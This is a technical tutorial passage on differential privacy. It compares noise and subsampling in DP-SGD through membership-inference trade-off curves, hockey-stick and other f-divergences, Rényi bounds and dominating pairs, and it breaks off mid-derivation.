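# Comparing Subsampling and Added Noise in Differential Privacy with Trade-off Curves and f-Divergences

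## What is compared: hiding a record by noise and hiding it by sampling

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing results computed from personal data. A procedure meets the standard if its possible outputs have nearly the same probabilities whether or not any one person's record is included. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of a 2006 conference paper, sets out the definition. According to *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024), Google, Apple, Microsoft and LinkedIn have since adopted the standard, as did the 2020 US census for its demographic data.

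A procedure with no randomness cannot meet the standard unless it ignores the data. An attacker who knew everybody else's record could run it twice, once with the target's record and once without, and see which result matches the published one. The curator of the data usually introduces randomness by adding noise to the result or by computing the result on a random sample of the data. Private training of neural networks does both, which makes it hard to tell how much protection each provides.

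### The definition

A dataset is a collection of records, each belonging to one person. A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases an output, such as a noisy average or the weights of a trained model. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

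$$\Pr[M(S)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in E]+\delta .$$

Replacing a dataset with its neighbour can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small slack δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε = 1. The bound holds in both directions because S and S′ are interchangeable. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's randomness. The data are treated as fixed, so the guarantee needs no assumption about where they came from or what the attacker already knows. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy.

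Differential privacy does not prevent every inference about a person. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, and an observer who knows that Alice smokes now rates her risk as high. This does not count as a leak under differential privacy, because the observer would reach the same conclusion if Alice had stayed out of the study.

"Differ in one record" has two common readings. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) replaces one record with another, which keeps the dataset the same size, while *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adds or removes a record. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a mechanism with an (ε, δ) guarantee under add-or-remove has a weaker guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under replacement, by the conversion in *Composition of Differential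 Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022). Comparing two published budgets without checking which reading each uses can therefore introduce a factor-of-two error in ε.

### Noise

If a clinic publishes how many of its patients have diabetes, adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1. The sensitivity Δ of a calculation is the largest change that one record can cause in the result, over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, so here Δ = 1. It depends on the calculation, not on the clinic's actual patients.

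The original method of Dwork and colleagues adds noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|/b). If the true count is s on one dataset and s′ on its neighbour, the densities of a published value y are proportional to exp(−|y − s|/b) and exp(−|y − s′|/b). Their ratio is at most exp(|s − s′|/b), by the triangle inequality, and |s − s′| is at most Δ. Setting b = Δ/ε therefore makes the ratio at most e^ε for every y, which is pure differential privacy. For the clinic, ε = 0.5 gives b = 2 and a typical error of about three patients, which would matter little in a clinic with thousands of patients.

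Gaussian noise behaves differently in the tails. Give it a standard deviation of σΔ, where σ is the noise multiplier, and let the neighbour's count be higher by Δ. The logarithm of the density ratio at y is then

$$\frac{y-s}{\sigma^{2}\Delta}-\frac{1}{2\sigma^{2}},$$

which grows without limit as y moves away from s. No finite ε covers every output, and δ has to absorb the rare extreme ones. How much it absorbs depends on the ε one picks, so a single Gaussian mechanism satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs. At σ = 1, the figures of Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁸. Both describe the same noise.

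Noise also protects less when a question is repeated. If the clinic answers the same question many times, adding fresh noise of mean zero each time, an analyst can average the answers to estimate the true one. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* points out this weakness in the naive version of adding noise. Averaging a hundred answers cuts the error tenfold. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because training them uses the same data thousands of times.

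### Sampling

Sampling here means drawing a random part of the dataset and computing only on that part. It does not refer to drawing noise from a distribution. The sampling rate q is the probability that a given record is included.

Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018) observe in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that nothing about a person can leak when the subsample leaves that person out. Subsampling also helps when the record is included, because the attacker does not know that it was. Output that seems to show the target's record might instead come from noise in a run that never used that record.

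Sampling alone protects badly, though. Dwork considers a curator who publishes a few rows drawn at random. Almost everyone is safe, but the people whose rows are drawn lose all privacy. Pure differential privacy rules this out, because a person who is not in the dataset has zero chance of having their row published, and e^ε times zero is still zero. The version with δ allows it. A mechanism that publishes each row with probability q and adds no noise satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = q, since the output distributions on the two datasets agree except in the fraction q of runs that expose the target. With n people and q = 1/n, each release exposes one complete record on average, which is a good reason to keep δ below 1/n, as Abadi and colleagues prefer.

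Sampling needs a private mechanism to work on, so the useful comparison is between noise alone and noise combined with sampling, usually with different amounts of noise in each. The sampling must also select people individually. According to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, using the whole dataset with probability q and otherwise none of it does not meaningfully improve privacy. An attacker who knows the other records can look for their traces in the output and work out whether the dataset was used.

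Apart from the strength of its privacy protection, sampling has the practical advantage that users can apply it even when they cannot change the noise. Balle and colleagues note that, as of 2018, Apple's iOS and Google's Chrome had the privacy parameters of their data collection fixed in the code. Users could still submit only a random part of their data.

### One step of private training

Stochastic gradient descent trains a neural network in small steps. Each step takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient for each one (the direction in parameter space in which the model's error on that example rises fastest), and moves the parameters the opposite way. Abadi and colleagues built DP-SGD, the private version that most later work analyses. One step of DP-SGD goes as follows.

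1. Draw a batch. Each of the N training examples enters independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the expected batch size.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch and clip it: divide g by max(1, ‖g‖/C), so that no gradient is longer than the clipping bound C.
3. Sum the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by L and move the parameters against the result.

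Suppose N = 60,000, L = 600, C = 1 and σ = 4, so q = 0.01. A gradient of length 5 is scaled down to length 1, while one of length 0.3 is unchanged. The noise on each coordinate has standard deviation 4, four times the most any single example can contribute to the sum.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the gradient sum, just as one patient could change the clinic's count by at most 1. Gradients can be arbitrarily long, so without clipping the sensitivity would be unbounded and no finite amount of noise would be enough. If each gradient is clipped to length C, adding or removing an example moves the sum by at most C. Replacing an example can move it by 2C, since two clipped gradients may point in opposite directions, so the choice between the two definitions of "neighbour" changes the noise required by a factor of two. Ordinary training often clips too, but usually after averaging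 the gradients, which doesn't limit each example's contribution to the average.

Differentially private SGD adds noise at every training step, so the privacy loss builds up with the number of steps T. Abadi and colleagues considered training normally and adding noise only to the final weights. In general, though, nobody has a tight description of how those weights depend on one example, and noise set for the worst case would ruin the model.

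DP-SGD uses both protections. In any one step of the example above, a given record has a 99 percent chance of sitting out, and in the remaining 1 percent its contribution disappears under much larger noise. Over a run of 10,000 steps it will still enter about 100 batches. Training on the full batch sets q = 1 and leaves noise as the only protection; the clinic's one-off count is in the same position. (Abadi and colleagues admit that real code shuffles the data and cuts it into batches, while their analysis assumes independent draws. That gap has its own literature, still growing with papers such as *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026).)

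### The attacker's game

Comparing protections requires an attack for them to resist. The standard attack is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the data. Researchers write it as a game, a convention from cryptography that Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) systematized for machine learning in *SoK*. For a fixed dataset and target record, a challenger flips a fair coin to decide whether to run the mechanism with or without that record. The attacker sees the output and guesses whether the record was included.

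In Kulynych and Honkela's account, the attacker in this game knows the mechanism, the target record and every other record in the dataset. They do not know the mechanism's random choices, which are the noise values and, under sampling, the records in each batch.

Real attackers rarely know this much, but the possibility is hard to rule out. Abadi and colleagues note that when data come from the public, an attacker may have supplied much of the dataset. Su justifies the assumption more generally, on the grounds that a guarantee that defeats this attacker is strong by construction. The choice of target also matters. Salem and colleagues distinguish a target that the challenger draws at random, which measures the risk to an average person, from one that the attacker picks, which covers outliers as well. Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, so it has to hold for every pair of neighbouring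 datasets, including pairs that differ in an outlier.

Back at the clinic, suppose the attacker knows that 120 of the other patients have diabetes and that the target has it too. The clinic publishes its count with Gaussian noise at σ = 1. The published figure is then centred on 121 if the target is a patient there and on 120 if not. The attacker decides to say "used" whenever the figure exceeds 121.64. Over 1,000 runs of each sort, the expected results are:

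| | Attacker says "used" | Attacker says "not used" |
|---|---|---|
| Record was used (1,000 runs) | 260 | 740 |
| Record was not used (1,000 runs) | 50 | 950 |

The false positive rate α is the share of unused records that the attacker calls used, here 50 in 1,000 or 5 percent. The false negative rate β is the share of used records that the attacker misses, 74 percent. The true positive rate is 1 − β, so 26 percent. (Dong and colleagues set the test up the other way round, with the presence of "Alice" as the null hypothesis, so their type I error is a missed member.)

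The attacker can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. Raising it to about 122.3 lowers the false positives to 10 in 1,000 and the hits to 92. Kulynych and Honkela restate the (ε, δ) inequality as a limit on this trade: the true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. The pair quoted earlier for this noise, ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, permits a true positive rate of roughly 80 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The best possible attack achieves only 9 percent, so the bound is correct but nearly useless at this false positive rate.

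### The task

Suppose two mechanisms train on the same data and have the same (ε, δ) guarantee. One uses the full batch with heavy noise, and the other uses small random batches with less noise per step. Which one protects a record better, and by how much, may depend on the attacker. An attacker who can tolerate almost no false accusations may find one mechanism easier to break, while an attacker content to be right slightly more often than chance may find the other easier. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives official advice on judging such guarantees, but comparing the two mechanisms requires more than their (ε, δ).

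To compare the mechanisms, we first describe each by its trade-off curve, which gives the lowest false negative rate any attacker can reach at each false positive rate, or by an equivalent family of divergences. We compute the curve for one training step, then for the whole run, and use it to determine how well different kinds of attackers would do. If the two curves cross, neither mechanism is better at every false positive rate, and ranking them requires another measure. We then check that the training code drew its batches the way the analysis assumes, and finally attack the result to see whether any real attack does better than the curve allows.

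## Describing a mechanism by a trade-off curve or by f-divergences

Varying the attacker's threshold on the clinic's noisy count over all values gives a curve of error rates, which includes the two pairs already worked out (5 and 74 percent, 1 and 91 percent). If no other way of guessing does better than a threshold, this curve describes everything the published count reveals about whether the target's record was included. The smallest δ at each ε, as a function of ε, contains the same information in a form that is more convenient for some calculations.

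### The best attack at each false positive rate

Write P for the distribution of the output without the target's record and Q for its distribution with the record. An attack is a rule φ that gives, for each output y, the probability with which the attacker says "used". Its false positive rate α_φ is the average of φ under P, and its false negative rate β_φ is one minus the average of φ under Q. In this notation the trade-off curve is

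$$T(P,Q)(\alpha)=\inf\{\beta_\phi : \alpha_\phi\le\alpha\}.$$

A higher curve means more privacy. If P and Q are identical, the curve is the straight line 1 − α, which an attacker can achieve by ignoring the output and saying "used" at random. If P and Q never produce the same output, the curve is zero everywhere.

The infimum runs over every possible rule, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a rule that attains it. The attacker computes the likelihood ratio q(y)/p(y), where p and q are the densities of P and Q, and answers "used" when the ratio exceeds some threshold h and "not used" when it falls below h. When the ratio equals h, they toss a coin with a suitable bias. Answering "used" on an output y raises the false positive rate in proportion to p(y) and the true positive rate in proportion to q(y), so the attacker should start with the outputs that have the largest ratios and continue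 until the false positive rate reaches its limit.

The proof is short. Call the likelihood-ratio rule φ* and let φ be any rule with a false positive rate no higher. Where q > hp, φ* equals 1, so φ* − φ is at least zero. Where q < hp, φ* equals 0, so φ* − φ is at most zero. The product (φ* − φ)(q − hp) is therefore never negative, and integrating it over all outputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi^*]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi]\;\ge\; h\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\phi^*]-\mathbb{E}_P[\phi]\big)\;\ge\;0 .$$

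So φ* catches at least as many used records as φ. (The lemma as stated in the appendix of Dong and colleagues inverts the ratio, but their proofs use it correctly.) Lowering the threshold slightly from h adds h hits per extra false positive, so the slope of the curve at that point is −h. The curve is steepest at the left, where the attacker relies on the outputs that give the strongest evidence that the record was used.

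Dong and colleagues turn the curve into a definition of privacy. Pick a trade-off curve f as the guarantee. A mechanism M is f-differentially private, or f-DP, if

$$T\big(M(S),M(S')\big)\;\ge\; f$$

at every false positive rate and for all neighbouring datasets S and S′. As with (ε, δ), the inequality must also hold with S and S′ swapped, which reflects the curve in the diagonal, because the two kinds of error trade places.

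A function f on [0, 1] is the trade-off curve of some pair of distributions exactly when it is convex, continuous, non-increasing and nowhere above 1 − α. The bound 1 − α comes from random guessing. The curve is convex because an attacker with two rules can choose between them at random, and so reach every point on the straight line between their error rates. Conversely, any such f is the curve of the pair P and Q, where P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q has the cumulative distribution function f(1 − x), with any leftover probability 1 − f(0) at the point 1. If a mechanism's curve starts below 1 at α = 0, some of its outputs occur only when the record is present, so the attacker sometimes learns the truth for certain. For example, the curator who publishes each row with probability q and adds no noise has the curve (1 − q)(1 − α).

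Rounding the clinic's count, plotting it or feeding it to another program cannot lower its trade-off curve. Anyone with the raw output could do the same processing, so any attack on the processed output also works on the raw output. In private training, a curve computed for the full sequence of noisy gradients therefore also holds for the final weights. David Blackwell's theorem gives the converse: if T(P, Q) is nowhere above T(P′, Q′), then some randomised processing turns P into P′ and Q into Q′.

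### Curves for Gaussian noise, Laplace noise and an (ε, δ) guarantee

Measure the clinic's published count in units of the noise's standard deviation and put the origin at the true count without the target. P is then N(0, 1) and Q is N(μ, 1). The likelihood ratio is exp(μy − μ²/2), which rises with y, so the best test is indeed a threshold t on y itself. Its error rates are α = 1 − Φ(t) and β = Φ(t − μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Solving the first equation for t and substituting gives the Gaussian curve

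$$G_\mu(\alpha)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big).$$

At μ = 1 and α = 0.05 the threshold is 1.645 and β = Φ(0.645) = 0.74, which is the clinic's table again.

A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if its trade-off curves for all neighbouring datasets lie on or above G_μ. For Gaussian noise with noise multiplier σ, the smallest μ that works is 1/σ. This also holds for vectors, because the likelihood ratio between two shifted copies of the noise depends only on position along the direction of the shift, which reduces the problem to one dimension. One full-batch step of DP-SGD at σ = 4 is therefore 0.25-GDP when neighbours differ by an added or removed record, even if the model has millions of weights. Dong and colleagues show that μ-GDP for one record gives kμ-GDP for k records. Replacing a record counts as two changes, so the same step is 0.5-GDP when neighbours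 differ by a replaced record. Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically non-private, since at μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates at 7 percent.

Laplace noise has a different shape. With scale b and sensitivity Δ, set ε = Δ/b. Beyond the higher of the two centres the likelihood ratio stays at e^ε however far out the output falls, and below the lower centre it stays at e^−ε. Constant ratios make straight stretches in the curve:

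$$T(\alpha)=\begin{cases}1-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha, & \alpha<e^{-\varepsilon}/2,\\[2pt] e^{-\varepsilon}/(4\alpha), & e^{-\varepsilon}/2\le\alpha\le 1/2,\\[2pt] e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\alpha), & \alpha>1/2.\end{cases}$$

An (ε, δ) guarantee has a curve too. It caps the true positive rate 1 − β at e^ε α + δ, as in the attacker's game. Swapping the datasets and applying the definition to the event that the attacker says "not used" gives a second cap: 1 − α is at most e^ε β + δ. Solving both for β gives

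$$\beta\;\ge\;1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\;\ge\;\frac{1-\delta-\alpha}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

These bounds are two straight lines that meet where both error rates equal (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). The guarantee's trade-off curve, f_{ε,δ}, is the higher of the two lines at each α, or zero where both are negative.

The link between privacy and testing goes back to *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008; journal version 2010), which showed that under pure differential privacy a test with false positive rate α has a true positive rate of at most e^ε α. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) extended this to δ > 0 and proved the converse: if every test on every pair of neighbours satisfies both linear bounds on its error rates, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Kairouz, Oh and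 Viswanath also drew the set of error rates an attacker can reach, which they named the privacy region and whose lower boundary is the trade-off curve. Dong and colleagues, who cite that work as their direct inspiration, let the boundary take any shape a trade-off curve can have.

With δ = 0, randomised response attains the two lines exactly. It reports a single bit truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. With only two possible outputs, the attacker has one informative test and can only mix it with blind guessing. A pure guarantee must cover this mechanism, but most other mechanisms that satisfy the guarantee give the attacker a higher false negative rate at some false positive rates. The table gives the lowest false negative rate in four cases with ε or μ equal to 1.

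| False positive rate | Gaussian noise, μ = 1 | Laplace noise, b = Δ | Any pure guarantee, ε = 1 | Any guarantee with ε = 1, δ = 0.127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.870 |
| 0.01 | 0.908 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.846 |
| 0.05 | 0.740 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.737 |
| 0.25 | 0.372 | 0.368 | 0.320 | 0.229 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.137 |

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the attacker catches 9 percent of used records with Gaussian noise and less than 3 percent with Laplace noise. At 25 percent, the attacker catches very slightly fewer with Gaussian noise. The comparison is uneven because Laplace noise with b = Δ has a standard deviation of 1.41Δ, against 1.00Δ for the Gaussian. The last column is a guarantee that the Gaussian mechanism satisfies. It nearly matches the Gaussian column at 5 percent and is much looser elsewhere. The number 0.127 is calculated using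 divergences.

### The hockey-stick divergence and the privacy profile

The f in "f-divergence" is unrelated to the f in "f-DP", though both denote convex functions. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues, 2020) uses f for both and mentions this in a footnote. Here, f denotes the trade-off curve and g denotes the function that defines a divergence.

An f-divergence measures how far Q is from P by averaging a convex function of the likelihood ratio:

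$$D_g(Q\|P)=\int p(y)\,g\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)dy,\qquad g \text{ convex},\; g(1)=0 .$$

Outputs that are possible only under Q contribute their probability times the limit of g(t)/t for large t. Because g is convex, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when P = Q. Processing the output cannot increase the divergence. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, credit the idea to Ali and Silvey and to Csiszár, and collect the main examples. Total variation distance uses g(t) = ½|t − 1|, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses t log t, and the chi-squared divergence uses (t − 1)².

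The example that matters most for privacy has g(t) = max(t − γ, 0) for a constant γ ≥ 1. Its graph is flat up to γ and then rises in a straight line, hence the name "hockey-stick divergence". Written out,

$$H_\gamma(Q\|P)=\int \max\{q(y)-\gamma p(y),\,0\}\,dy=\max_E\,\big[Q(E)-\gamma P(E)\big].$$

The second equality holds because the best event E contains every output with q > γp and no output with q < γp. That event is the likelihood-ratio test with threshold γ.

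Now set γ = e^ε. The definition of differential privacy requires Q(E) − e^ε P(E) ≤ δ for every event E, which is the same as H_{e^ε}(Q‖P) ≤ δ. The smallest δ that works at a given ε is therefore

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\sup_{S,S'} H_{e^{\varepsilon}}\big(M(S)\,\|\,M(S')\big),$$

with the supremum over neighbouring datasets. Balle and colleagues trace this identity to a 2013 paper by Barthe and Olmedo on verifying programs. They brought it into the analysis of algorithms and named the function δ(ε) the privacy profile. Readers who follow the references will meet the same divergence as the α-divergence, the E_γ-divergence and the elementary divergence.

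The profile also equals the probability under Q that the privacy loss L = log(q/p) exceeds ε, minus e^ε times the probability of the same event under P. Many older analyses drop the subtracted term. That leaves a valid upper bound, but for Gaussian noise with μ = 1 at ε = 1 the bound is 0.309 and the true value is 0.127. The textbook formula for Gaussian noise is looser still. It bounds δ by 1.25 exp(−ε²σ²/2) for ε below 1, and at σ = 1 this bound approaches 0.76 as ε approaches 1.

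Exact profiles for the two standard kinds of noise are simple enough to write down. Balle and colleagues derive the one for Laplace noise and take the Gaussian one from earlier work by Balle and Wang:

$$\delta_{\text{Gauss}}(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right),\qquad \delta_{\text{Laplace}}(\varepsilon)=\max\{0,\;1-e^{(\varepsilon-\Delta/b)/2}\}.$$

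People usually describe Laplace noise with b = Δ just as "ε = 1", but it also satisfies ε = 0.5 with δ = 0.22. Its privacy profile, which gives δ for each ε, reaches zero at ε = 1 and stays there. The Gaussian profile shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

### From the curve to the profile and back

The line of slope −e^ε that touches the trade-off curve f from below crosses the vertical axis at height 1 − δ(ε). A line of this slope through any point (α, f(α)) on the curve crosses the axis at f(α) + e^ε α, and the touching line has the lowest such crossing. One minus its height is therefore the largest value of 1 − f(α) − e^ε α. This is the true positive rate minus e^ε times the false positive rate, maximised over all attacks, which is the hockey-stick divergence δ(ε).

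The convex conjugate of f is f*(x) = sup_α (xα − f(α)), and with it the rule becomes

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=1+f^*(-e^{\varepsilon}).$$

Going back, each pair (ε, δ(ε)) keeps the curve above the two lines of f_{ε,δ(ε)}, and the curve is the highest of all these bounds:

$$f(\alpha)=\sup_{\varepsilon\ge 0} f_{\varepsilon,\delta(\varepsilon)}(\alpha).$$

A convex curve is the upper envelope of its supporting lines, so a trade-off curve can be converted to hockey-stick divergences and back without losing information. Dong and colleagues prove that, for a symmetric curve f (one that is its own mirror image), a mechanism is f-DP if and only if it satisfies (ε, δ(ε))-DP for every ε ≥ 0. Gaussian and Laplace noise have symmetric curves. An asymmetric pair of distributions P and Q requires both H_γ(Q‖P) and H_γ(P‖Q).

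Here is the calculation for μ = 1 and ε = 1. At threshold t the slope of the Gaussian curve is −exp(μt − μ²/2), minus the likelihood ratio. Setting it equal to −e^ε gives

$$t=\frac{\mu}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}=1.5 .$$

The false positive rate there is 1 − Φ(1.5) = 0.0668 and the false negative rate is Φ(0.5) = 0.6915. So

$$\delta = 1-0.6915-2.718\times 0.0668\approx 0.127 .$$

In the clinic example, the attacker guesses that a person's record was used when the published count exceeds 121.5. This guess is wrong in 67 of 1,000 runs without the record and right in 309 of 1,000 runs with it. Multiplying the 67 wrong guesses by e accounts for 182 of the right ones, and δ must account for the other 127.

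The same formula for t explains why the budget ε = 4.4, δ = 10⁻⁵ was so uninformative about an attacker with a 1 percent false positive rate. The budget describes the same noise, but its line touches the curve at t = 4.9, where the false positive rate is about one in two million. The bound is exact at that rate and very loose at 1 percent.

The full probability distribution of the privacy loss is a third equivalent description. *On f-Divergences* (2018) proves that the hockey-stick divergences in both directions determine this distribution when it has no jumps, and that differentiating them with respect to γ gives the distribution. Methods that track privacy over thousands of training steps often use the loss distribution because the losses of successive steps add.

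### What other divergences keep and lose

Every smooth f-divergence is a weighted blend of hockey-stick divergences. A hockey stick bends at one point, γ. A smooth convex g bends everywhere, by an amount that its second derivative g″ measures, so one can assemble g from hockey sticks in the right proportions. For P and Q that share the same possible outputs, Sason and Verdú obtain

$$D_g(Q\|P)=\int_1^\infty\Big[g''(\gamma)\,H_\gamma(Q\|P)+\gamma^{-3}g''(1/\gamma)\,H_\gamma(P\|Q)\Big]d\gamma .$$

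When the two directions agree, as they do for Gaussian and Laplace noise, substituting γ = e^ε turns the formula into a weighted integral of the privacy profile. The weights show which part of the profile each measure depends on.

| Measure | In terms of the profile | Gaussian noise, μ = 1 | Laplace noise, b = Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | δ(0) | 0.383 | 0.393 |
| KL | ∫ (1 + e^−ε) δ(ε) dε | 0.500 | 0.368 |
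| Chi-squared | 2 ∫ (e^ε + e^−2ε) δ(ε) dε | 1.718 | 0.857 |

Total variation depends only on the privacy profile at ε = 0. KL weights the profile fairly evenly over ε, while the weight in chi-squared grows like e^ε, so rare outputs that reveal a lot dominate it. The Gaussian mechanism has the smaller total variation but the larger KL and chi-squared, so which kind of noise looks more private depends on the measure. The measures can disagree without any of them being wrong because the two trade-off curves cross. Crossing curves leave the two mechanisms unranked, but any single number ranks every pair.

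If one mechanism's trade-off curve lies on or above another's everywhere, its f-divergences are all at most as large. Su uses Blackwell's theorem to show that if processing the outputs cannot increase a measure of privacy loss, that measure depends on P and Q only through their trade-off curve. KL, for example, is the integral of −log|f′(α)| over α from 0 to 1, where f is the trade-off curve. The condition on processing excludes some familiar distances, such as Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far one must move probability to turn P into Q). Multiplying every output by ten multiplies this distance by ten, though the attacker learns nothing new.

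A natural repair is to use a whole family of numbers. The Rényi divergence of order s > 1 is

$$R_s(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{s-1}\log\int p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)^{s}dy ,$$

and a mechanism satisfies Rényi differential privacy at order s if R_s stays below a stated bound for all neighbouring datasets. As Asoodeh and colleagues point out, R_s is a rescaled f-divergence with g(t) = (t^s − 1)/(s − 1). At s = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. For Gaussian noise it is sμ²/2. Researchers like it because the bounds simply add when a mechanism runs repeatedly, and Abadi and colleagues analysed DP-SGD with a close relative of it. Since s ranges over all orders above 1, one might expect the family to carry as much information as the curve.

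A mechanism's Rényi divergences carry less information than its trade-off curve. Dong and colleagues show this by comparing randomised response at ε = 1 with Gaussian noise at μ = 1. Randomised response has the smaller Rényi divergence at every order, so it looks at least as private by that measure, but its total variation is larger, at 0.462 against 0.383. An attacker who balances the two kinds of error can get both down to 27 percent against randomised response but only to 31 percent against Gaussian noise.

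The same example limits how tight an (ε, δ) guarantee derived from Rényi bounds can be. In *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function*, Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021) show that at δ = 0.3, Gaussian noise needs ε = 0.277, while randomised response needs at least 0.471. Both mechanisms satisfy the Gaussian's Rényi bounds at every order, so any correct conversion of those bounds must give an ε of at least 0.471 for both.

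The loss comes from using bounds on the Rényi divergences. The exact divergences of a known pair P and Q generally determine the profile, through an inverse Laplace transform that is awkward to compute numerically. Bounding each divergence gives less information, as Zhu and colleagues stress, because many different pairs of distributions satisfy the same bounds.

The standard conversion is much looser than this example requires. It turns a Rényi bound ρ at order s into δ = exp(−(s − 1)(ε − ρ)). For Gaussian noise with μ = 1 at ε = 4.4, the best order is s = 4.9, which gives δ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴, about fifty times the true value. Asoodeh and colleagues derived the best possible conversion from a bound at a single order by finding which pairs of values a Rényi-type divergence and a hockey-stick divergence can take together. In their DP-SGD examples, this conversion allowed about a hundred more training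 steps for the same privacy budget.

For some mechanisms the Rényi divergence is infinite. If the noise has variance 2 on one dataset and variance 1 on its neighbour, R_s is infinite in one direction at every order from 2 upwards, while the profile is still well defined and gives a useful guarantee.

### One pair of distributions for all datasets

A trade-off curve describes one pair of neighbouring datasets, but a privacy guarantee has to cover every pair. For Gaussian noise, a pair whose true results differ by the full sensitivity has the lowest curve at every false positive rate, so its curve gives a guarantee that holds for every pair.

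Other mechanisms have no such worst pair. One example is the curator who publishes each row with probability q = 0.1. If P is the output without the target's row, the curve is 0.9(1 − α). Swapping the datasets gives its mirror image, 1 − α/0.9 until it reaches zero. The original is lower only at small α. The minimum of the two isn't convex, so it isn't a trade-off curve. The best valid guarantee is the highest convex curve that fits under both, which is the straight line 0.9 − α until it reaches zero. This is the guarantee ε = 0, δ = 0.1.

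Zhu and colleagues handle the general case with dominating pairs. Two distributions A and B dominate a mechanism M if

$$H_\gamma\big(M(S)\,\|\,M(S')\big)\;\le\;H_\gamma(A\|B)\qquad\text{for all neighbouring } S,S' \text{ and all } \gamma\ge 0 .$$

In other words, A and B are at least as easy to tell apart as the mechanism's outputs on any two neighbouring datasets, whatever false positive rate the attacker chooses. The pair is tight if, at every γ, the right-hand side equals the supremum of the left-hand side over neighbouring datasets. A mechanism is f-DP with f = T(A, B) exactly when A and B dominate it.

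The values of γ below 1 are needed, even though ε ≥ 0 only requires γ ≥ 1, because they give the divergences in the reverse direction. Without them, the pairs of successive steps do not combine correctly. An earlier version of the paper left them out, and reviewers noticed the problem.

Every mechanism has a tight dominating pair, even when no two datasets attain it. A hockey-stick profile is convex and decreasing, equals 1 at γ = 0 and is never below max(1 − γ, 0). The supremum over neighbours has the same properties, since a supremum of convex functions is convex. Zhu and colleagues prove that any function with these properties is the profile of some pair (A, B). They take B uniform on [0, 1] and derive the cumulative distribution function of A from the profile, much as one recovers P and Q from a trade-off curve.

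The constructed pair is always defined on [0, 1], however complicated the mechanism's real output is. The hard part is finding the profile, or a good upper bound on it. For one full-batch step of DP-SGD, the tight pair is known to be N(0, 1) and N(1/σ, 1). This pair of Gaussians covers every possible dataset and all the model's weights. If the step samples its batch, a mixture of the two Gaussians replaces one of them.

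## Reading an attacker's success from the curve

Each point on a trade-off curve gives the error rates of some attack, and attackers with different aims choose different points. Someone guessing about thousands of people may want as many correct guesses as possible, while a blackmailer needs only a few names but has to be nearly sure of them. The same curve f gives the best result either can achieve.

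### Advantage

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) defined a membership attack's advantage as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Blind guessing has advantage 0 and perfect knowledge has advantage 1. If a fair coin decides whether the record is included in the data, an attacker with advantage η guesses correctly with probability (1 + η)/2.

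At false positive rate α the best attack has a true positive rate of 1 − f(α), so the largest possible advantage is

$$\eta=\max_{\alpha}\,\big(1-\alpha-f(\alpha)\big),$$

the widest vertical gap between the curve and the line of random guessing.

This number equals the total variation distance between P and Q, the output distributions without and with the record. For any attack φ, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is

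$$\int \phi(y)\,\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)\,dy .$$

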